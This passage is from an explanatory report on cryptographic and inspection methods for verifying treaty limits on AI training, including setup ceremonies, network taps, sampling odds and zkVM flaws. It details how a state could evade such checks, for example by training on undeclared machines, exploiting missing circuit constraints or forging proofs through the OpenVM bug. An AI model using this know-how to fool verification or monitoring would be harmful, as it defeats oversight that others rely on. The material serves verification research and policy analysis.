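To build trust in the equipment, Britain and Norway made identical copies, so that inspectors could pick one at random for the measurement and take another away to dismantle. A host who had tampered with one copy out of two would run a 50 percent risk of exposure. But this method can't reveal a flaw in the design that all the copies share, which was Todd's complaint about the software in Zcash's first ceremony. The exercise showed that the procedure was workable, but Britain and Norway are allies, and no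 disarmament agreement has used it.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak used an idea from cryptography to design a warhead inspection protocol that needs no information barrier. It tests whether a warhead matches another that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and leaves bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. The pattern would reveal the warhead's design, so the host secretly puts bubbles in the detectors beforehand, just enough that every detector should end up with the same total. The table gives an invented example.

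| Detector | Bubbles at the start | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 at every detector and learn nothing about the design. The fake stands out at the second detector, because chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by only about 32. The host also has to vary the starting numbers at random, the way real counts vary. Otherwise, the inspectors could use the variation in the totals to work out how many bubbles were there at the start.

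A dishonest host could prepare a set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the one they are testing. A host who prepared one set for each would have a 50 percent chance of going undetected in one test, but a 3 percent chance of going undetected in five.

In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes, but the method has not led to a treaty either. The protocol is closer to the random sampling in the plan for proving a training run than to a setup ceremony, because the inspectors rely on choices they make after the host has prepared the detectors, and neither side keeps a secret it could use to falsify later tests.

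### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, also has a ceremony. Computers use digital signatures to check that the addresses are genuine, and the chain of signatures ends in a single root key. Since 2010 ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the system, has normally held four ceremonies a year to use this key, each at one of two secure sites in the United States.

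Volunteers from many countries, including China and Russia, have taken part in ICANN's ceremonies for the root key of the internet's domain name system. Each site has seven volunteers, and ICANN normally needs at least three of them to open the boxes containing the smart cards that activate the key. ICANN streams each ceremony and publishes the script, software and logs, so outsiders can check that the staff followed the procedure. The arrangement has lasted 16 years, and the Chinese and Russian national domains both depend on signatures from the root.

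Unlike a trapdoor, which must not survive the ceremony, the root key has to be kept, so ICANN stores copies in tamper-resistant devices at both sites. The foreign volunteers can watch and withhold their help, but the devices are on American soil, and a government that seized them could try to extract the key. A properly run setup ceremony would leave no trapdoor to seize. A country that lost confidence in ICANN could tell its own networks to trust another key, but if it lost confidence in a setup ceremony, it would have no similar way to make a rival's proofs trustworthy.

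### Reasons to accept

A state that joined a setup ceremony would give away less than Russia did in Sarov. It would use its own computer at home, admit no inspectors and hand over no equipment. Its share would be a random number unrelated to its weapons, AI models or data centres.

Verification often forces states to choose between transparency and security. Harack, Trager and colleagues give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have needed access to the civilian biotechnology industry and perhaps to its trade secrets. The researchers suggest that a method that reveals nothing except compliance might avoid this conflict entirely. A setup ceremony reveals no state secrets, although the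 inspections that accompany a training proof might.

A participating state would also depend less on its rival. The Americans in Sarov had to judge a Russian machine through a Russian camera, whereas in a ceremony they could rely on their own share.

The mathematics is public, so each government can have its own experts check it and invite others to look for mistakes. Harack and colleagues suggest that technical teams from rival states could develop verification tools together, as American and Soviet teams did during the Cold War, or develop them in the open and offer prizes for finding flaws. Prizes would suit a setup protocol well. A large one might have led someone to find the surplus elements in Zcash's Sprout parameters before the ceremony.

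Governments have also been willing to accept less than certainty. In the Trilateral Initiative, negotiators assumed that cheating could start to matter strategically at about 1 percent of the monitored inventory, and used that figure to decide how many items to sample. The cryptographic guarantee is much stricter, if its assumptions hold.

### Reasons to refuse

Few officials could judge those assumptions. Ministers can understand why 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium should produce three green lights, but nearly all of them would have to ask their government's cryptographers whether a security proof in the algebraic group model is good enough for a treaty. Many of those cryptographers work for intelligence agencies, which may know about attacks that they can't discuss with the negotiators. An agency that could break the curve would even have a reason to recommend it. Public review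 is an imperfect substitute for the cryptographers' advice, since the flaw in Sprout went unnoticed for a long time.

Agencies also prefer their own algorithms and distrust foreign standards. Hash functions allow an easy compromise because a state can use several at once, as Harack and colleagues suggest for important commitments. It could hash its training log with both an American and a Chinese function, so that anyone trying to substitute another log would have to break both.

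A ceremony can't combine curves like this, because every participant has to update the same points. If each state insisted on its own curve, they would need two ceremonies and two proofs of every claim. National standards wouldn't help much. The main US government standard for elliptic curves doesn't include any pairing-friendly curves. China's SM9 standard does use one, but it belongs to the same family as BN254 and uses numbers of about the same size, so the doubts about BN254 probably apply to it too.

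A state may also suspect that its rival is better at breaking codes, and negotiating over a curve could make the suspicion worse. If the United States proposed BLS12-381, Chinese officials might wonder whether American agencies had already broken it, and a Chinese rejection could make American officials suspect the same of China. American negotiators would struggle to explain why a new treaty should depend on the kind of mathematics that the NSA wants US national security systems to abandon.

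These objections are mostly about the trapdoor and the curve. A government that refused to join a ceremony for these reasons could still accept hash-based proofs, although it would need advice from the same experts.

### Two plans that don't depend on a ceremony

Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. Naci Cankaya makes this point in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya proposes instead that each state rely only on digital equipment it made itself and treat everyone else's as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

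Some parts would still have to satisfy both sides, but these would contain no digital logic. One example is a splitter that copies the light in an optical fibre. The simplest kind is made of glass strands fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

The system would work in five steps.

1. Devices on the network cables hash the data that enter and leave a group of the proving state's AI servers. The verifying state receives only the hashes.
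2. The proving state keeps the data, or a way to reproduce them. It also recalculates the hashes to make sure that the devices sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random. The proving state loads the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside its own facility.
4. At least three sets of computers repeat the work separately. The proving state trusts one, the verifying state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
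5. A result leaves the facility only if all of them agree, and both states receive the same copy.

A malicious device could try to hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light signals. To prevent this, the proving state's equipment would convert each outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, and the verifying state would compare the new signal with the original. The verifying state's computer could still leak a tiny amount of information by giving a wrong answer on purpose, because each disagreement would reveal one bit, a single yes or no. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

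They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a fault indicates cheating. A hash that doesn't match could result from cheating or from a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifying state treated every technical error as a violation, but excusing every error would let a cheat pass off violations as malfunctions. Cryptographic proofs would pose the same problem, because a proof that fails to verify doesn't show why it failed.

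Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's tentative plan B. If they become practical enough, they could replace the isolated computers, and none of the verifying state's machines would handle the private data. The network devices would remain, but their hashes need no ceremony. So the two states would need a ceremony only if they moved to plan B and chose a proof system with a trapdoor.

Cankaya also expects that checking total training computation would not be enough. It would give little information about whether a state was using only approved models, for example, or using them for forbidden purposes. If negotiators wanted rules about how models are used, a proof that training stayed under a computation cap would be only a small part of the evidence they needed.

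Harack and colleagues start the same way, with commitments that the verifying state can test later, but they would run the tests in a neutral data centre that the states built and guarded together. One version of their plan uses confidential computing, a set of security features in some existing AI chips that keep data secret while a program runs. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial manufacturers to protect such features from foreign governments or their own. The second version uses network devices. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or more independently designed devices could be used if the states can't agree on one, and Cankaya bases the whole system on that idea. Neither version depends on zero-knowledge proofs.

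The two plans also differ in how soon they might be ready. Harack and colleagues think that rules about computation in data centres can't be verified today but could be within five years if governments made a serious effort. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install in weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Both plans need inspectors to check buildings and wiring, which is politically difficult while on-site inspections are in decline.

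### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have not negotiated far enough to face such a choice. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They scheduled the next round for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

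Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview afterwards that the leaders had agreed on the principle that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That aim would be hard to combine with a cap on training.

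The September announcement and Bessent's account include no limit on training and no method of verification. No known agreement between governments calls for proofs about AI training. Such a proof could not test the promise about military decisions, because it would show how a state made a model but not who gives the order to use it. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI-enabled weapons especially hard to verify, and rate the prospects as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious work.

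Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are likely to deal with import duties and the future of their tariff truce.

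## What must still be trusted after a perfect ceremony?

If every participant in a ceremony destroyed their share and nobody can break the curve, a valid proof shows that the prover knows private values that satisfy every constraint in the circuit. It doesn't show that those values came from the declared machines, that the constraints express the treaty's cap, or that the state did no other training elsewhere. Hash-based proofs, which need no ceremony, have the same limits.

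### From the machines to the record

In the training plan of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, random checks against the published Merkle roots can show that the multiplications are correct, but not which machines did them. A state could train a small, permitted model on hidden machines and publish the roots from that run, while its declared data centre trained a much larger model. Every sampled multiplication would be correct and every proof would pass.

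The plan therefore relies on a tap, the network device that hashes messages between servers, which the prover doesn't control. When the verifier samples a value that one server sent to another, the prover must show that the same value appears under both its own root and the tap's root. In the example, the cables carried the larger model's messages, so the values under the two roots would not match.

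The verifying state could install its own tap or rely on a programmable network card with signed software inside the prover's servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the card weaker against anyone who can tamper with its software or supply chain, as a rival state might.

Even a trustworthy tap may miss a job small enough to run on one server, because chips in the same server exchange data over internal links. No suitable tap exists yet. One would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second on hardware that both sides could inspect. The designers also need a fixed rule for matching a model's values to the bytes on the cable, because today's communication software arranges those bytes differently under different settings.

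### The arithmetic the chips performed

A proof can also describe arithmetic slightly different from what the chips performed. ZKML and ezkl, two of the systems that prove a model's outputs, convert the model to fixed-point numbers by multiplying each value by a power of two and rounding down to a whole number (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*).

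A fixed-point format with a scale of 2¹⁶ multiplies 0.00001 by 65,536 to get 0.66, then rounds it down to 0. Floating-point formats store an exponent with each number, so they can represent very small values. If a weight starts at 0 and training adds 0.00001 to it 100,000 times, a chip that keeps the total in 32-bit floating point gets about 1, while the fixed-point version stays at 0. A finer scale would reduce the error but make the proof take more computation.

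Over a whole training run, such differences could add up until the fixed-point proof described a different model from the one actually trained. The verifying state could accept an approximate match, but the prover could then choose any result within the tolerance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' circuit instead checks the chip's own rounding. It splits each number into sign, exponent and digits and tests them with whole-number equations. But Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add numbers in different orders and handle rounding and very small values differently, so each currently needs its own hand-built circuit. Nobody yet knows how many tests would confirm that a circuit matches a chip.

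A mismatch between the circuit and the chip would usually make the circuit reject honest work, which test runs should reveal. A circuit that accepts other results as well as the chip's is more dangerous, because honest test runs would still pass.

### What random checks can miss

If 1 percent of the entries in a matrix product are false, the chance that the plan's 4,605 random checks miss them all is

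0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

Every 230 or so checks reduce the chance of a miss by a factor of ten, so 4,605 checks reduce it by a factor of about 10^20. The plan includes only 500 checks on the outputs of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, because each of these checks requires much more recalculation.

| False entries | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all | Chance that 500 checks miss them all |
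|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻²¹¹ | 10⁻²³ |
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 95% | 99.5% |

Restoring the 10⁻²⁰ figure when only 0.1 percent of entries are false would take 46,052 checks, and about ten times the proving work.

These figures apply to one matrix product that the verifier has already chosen to examine, so the 10⁻²⁰ figure greatly overstates the certainty about a whole run. The verifier must also sample a training step that is false. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one step among 100,000 is false, the same size sample has only a 1 percent chance of including it.

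This matters more for a ban on certain training data than for a cap on computation, because a state might need only a few steps to teach a model something forbidden. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that rules about data need denser sampling.

Hardware makes mistakes even when no one has tampered with it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies of large data centres that found about one silent error, meaning an error the system doesn't detect, per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 silent errors. If the run had 100,000 steps and each error fell in a different step, 0.1 to 1 percent of steps would be affected, so a sample of 1,000 steps would include about one to ten affected steps.

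The prover answers a challenge by running the step again, and the second run would probably not repeat an error from the first. If that error had changed a committed value, an honest prover could not reproduce the published root. The plan treats missing or irreproducible data as a failure, because a cheating prover could otherwise claim to have lost incriminating data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that telling honest faults from cheating is an open problem.

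### A circuit with a missing constraint

Circuit designers often let the prover supply an answer, called a hint, because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. For a square root of 36, the prover supplies 6 and the circuit checks that 6 × 6 = 36. But in arithmetic modulo 101, 95 × 95 also equals 36. If the rest of the calculation needs 6, the circuit must include another constraint to exclude 95.

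A cap on computation could fail in a similar way. Suppose the cap is 50 units and a state uses 60 in each of two months. The total is 120, which leaves 19 modulo 101, so a circuit that compares the remainder with 50 would accept it. Real circuits use a much larger modulus, but the virtual machine in the training plan uses one of only about 2³¹, so a count of 10²⁵ operations has to be split into several pieces, and the circuit must check the size of each one.

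Mistakes of this kind are common. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 security flaws in systems that use compact proofs. It excluded flaws in setup ceremonies, so a perfect ceremony would have prevented none of the 141. Circuits accounted for 99 of the flaws, and 95 of those were due to too few constraints. Of all the flaws, 124 threatened soundness and only three threatened zero knowledge, so the verifying state is more at risk from such mistakes than the proving state.

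Attempts to speed up proving can introduce more circuit errors. Xue and colleagues found that up to 48.7 percent of the constraints in circuits for neural networks were redundant, and removing them reduced proving time by as much as 72.8 percent. But two constraints can each be redundant only while the other remains. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and checks that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Given the sum, either range check implies the other, so a designer can safely remove one. If the designer removes both, x can be 50 and y can be −40. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still imply it.

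### When the rule itself is wrong

A circuit can enforce its rule perfectly even if the rule doesn't match what the negotiators meant. For example, the training plan's running total of operations doesn't include those used in failed experiments, or those another model used to write some of the training text. The negotiators have to specify in the treaty whether those count.

A larger loophole is that a run can start from weights that have already been trained. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations. A state trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴, then declares a new run that starts from the finished weights and uses another 9 × 10²⁴. Both proofs are valid, but the final model has been trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The state could also do the first run secretly and present the result as the starting point of its only declared run.

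The plan's main security argument doesn't establish where the starting weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that to a later extension, which would need an exact public procedure for generating the weights. Until then, the agreement would have to require either fresh random weights or a proof for every earlier run, and the parties would need another way to check that the prover had complied.

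### The OpenVM flaw

In 2026, an AI system found a missing check in openvm-pairing, a software library for OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) like RISC Zero. Programs running on OpenVM can call this library to check pairing equations, for example when they verify a Groth16 proof or a KZG commitment.

Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, explain what went wrong. A pairing check has two stages. The first produces a number f, and the second raises f to an enormous power, which gives 1 only if the equation is true. Proving the second stage is expensive, so the library used a shortcut. The prover supplies two hints, c and u, and the library checks that

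f × u = c^λ,

where λ is a fixed exponent. This is a valid test only if u belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the library never checked that it did.

A small example modulo 101 shows the consequence. Suppose the pairing equation holds when f⁴ ≡ 1, which happens when f is 1, 10, 91 or 100. Let λ be 50, and suppose u must be one of those four numbers.

| | True equation | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
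| f | 10 | 2 |
| f⁴ | 1 | 16 |
| Hints from the prover | u = 91, c = 1 | u = 51, c = 1 |
| f × u | 910, which leaves 1 | 102, which leaves 1 |
| c⁵⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| Is u permitted? | Yes | No |

Without the last line, a forger could make any false equation pass by choosing c = 1 and u = 1/f. In the real library, u has six parts, and three of them must be zero. Version 1.6.0 added those three checks.

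Until then, a dishonest prover could have forged Groth16 proofs on BN254, or KZG proofs on BLS12-381, that a program using the library would have accepted. The forger did not need the trapdoor, so the attack could have worked no matter how many people had contributed to the ceremony or whether they had destroyed their secrets.

OpenVM's own proof system correctly proved that the program had run as written, but the program relied on a library that accepted false equations. A training proof could have a similar flaw if its checking program verified pairing-based proofs inside a virtual machine. The hash-based training plan does not need pairings, but it also relies on hints, which are intermediate values that the prover's chips supply and the checking program must test properly.

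The security firm zkSecurity, where Chaliasos and Pham work, first scanned OpenVM with general-purpose AI models, which labelled several findings serious, but none was exploitable. The firm's specialised system, zkao, found the real flaw after more than nine and a half hours. People then confirmed it and reported it to OpenVM, whose maintainers rated it critical. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, confirms that the missing check could produce incorrect results. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) rates its severity 8.7, or "high".

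Rival states can use AI in the same way, so the verifying state would need to keep searching for such flaws after the agreement took effect.

### Testing the proof software

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a missing constraint, because an honest prover gets the right answer with or without it. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAK, a tool that behaves like a dishonest prover. It runs a program, changes one of the recorded values and checks whether the constraints still accept the record. If they do, BEAK makes a complete proof and gives it to the normal verifier.

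In one case, also in OpenVM, an instruction contained the number 4,095, which the circuit stored in two parts as 255 + 15 × 256. The circuit failed to check that the second part was below 16. A prover could change the 15 to 31, turning 4,095 into 8,191, and prove a calculation different from the one in the program.

Wen and colleagues tested six widely used zkVMs and found 14 new bugs in four of them, all of which the developers have fixed. The developers of three zkVMs had independently made the same mistake, which allowed a program to change a storage location that must always contain zero. Two rival states should each write their own software, but they could still both make the same mistake.

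BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs, but only one of the five in RISC Zero, the zkVM that the training plan uses as its example. Many of the bugs it missed require a forger to change several values together. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) had earlier reported a RISC Zero bug that earned a $50,000 reward, in software that auditors had already reviewed. The training plan would add eight specialised circuits to the virtual machine, and each could contain bugs of its own.

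The program that checks the finished proof can be wrong too. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (October 2026) reported a flaw in the verifier of SP1, another zkVM. The verifier might accept a proof whose declared data dimensions didn't match the data it contained. The verifying state can reduce this risk by writing its own verifier and requiring every proof to pass both it and the standard one.

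Mathematical proofs about the software are stronger evidence than testing. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used AI agents to help audit the Miden zkVM. The work produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of the zkVM's core library were correct, and the agents' tools uncovered an unchecked hint that would have let a prover forge signatures. But such a proof shows only that the software matches its specification, so people still have to check that the specification meets the treaty's requirements.

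### Computers that nobody declared

Even perfect software and a perfect tap show only what happened on the declared machines. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, in which nothing is missing. A training proof can help show that a declaration is correct, but it can't show that it is complete. In cryptography, completeness instead means that an honest prover can convince the verifier.

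Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers, including environmental sampling under the 1997 Additional Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no member has ever done so.

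Chips are a natural starting point for finding undeclared training. Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. If records showed that a state had acquired 200,000 advanced chips and inspectors could find only 180,000, the missing 20,000 would be a serious concern, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips.

Those 16,384 chips would draw about 11 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal a site of that size. If the state divided the chips among ten buildings, each would need just over a megawatt and be harder to notice. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that future developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly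 increase what the same number of chips can do, so an inventory that is accurate enough today may not be later.

Satellites and intelligence services can show roughly how much a country is investing in chips and power, but Harack and colleagues think they can't reliably show what the computers are doing. Inspections and chip accounting would therefore have to locate the computers before proofs could show how the state used them.

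### The remaining assumptions

The table lists what a verifying state would have to accept if its rival used a pairing-based proof of a sampled training run.

| Assumption | Who can check it | Does a ceremony affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one participant chose a random share and destroyed it | Only that participant can know | Yes, this is what the ceremony is for |
| Nobody can compute the trapdoor from the parameters | Cryptographers can look for attacks but can't rule out secret ones | More participants don't help |
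| The verification key comes from the ceremony | Anyone with the transcript | Yes |
| The rule says what the states agreed | Negotiators and technical experts from both states | No |
| The circuit has every constraint it needs | Experts from both states, and the public if the circuit is published | No, but a repair under Groth16 needs a new phase two |
| The proof software, its libraries and the verifier work correctly | Both states, through testing, separate programs and computer-checked proofs | No |
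| The circuit's arithmetic matches the chips | Both states, by testing sample chips | No |
| The tap records the real traffic | Inspectors from both states, if they can examine the device and the cables | No |
| The starting weights contain no undeclared training | The verifying state, if the prover must show how it generated them | No |
| The random checks are unpredictable and numerous enough | The verifying state chooses them; others can check how it did so | No |
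| The proving state has declared all its relevant computers | Inspectors, chip accountants and intelligence services, but never with certainty | No |
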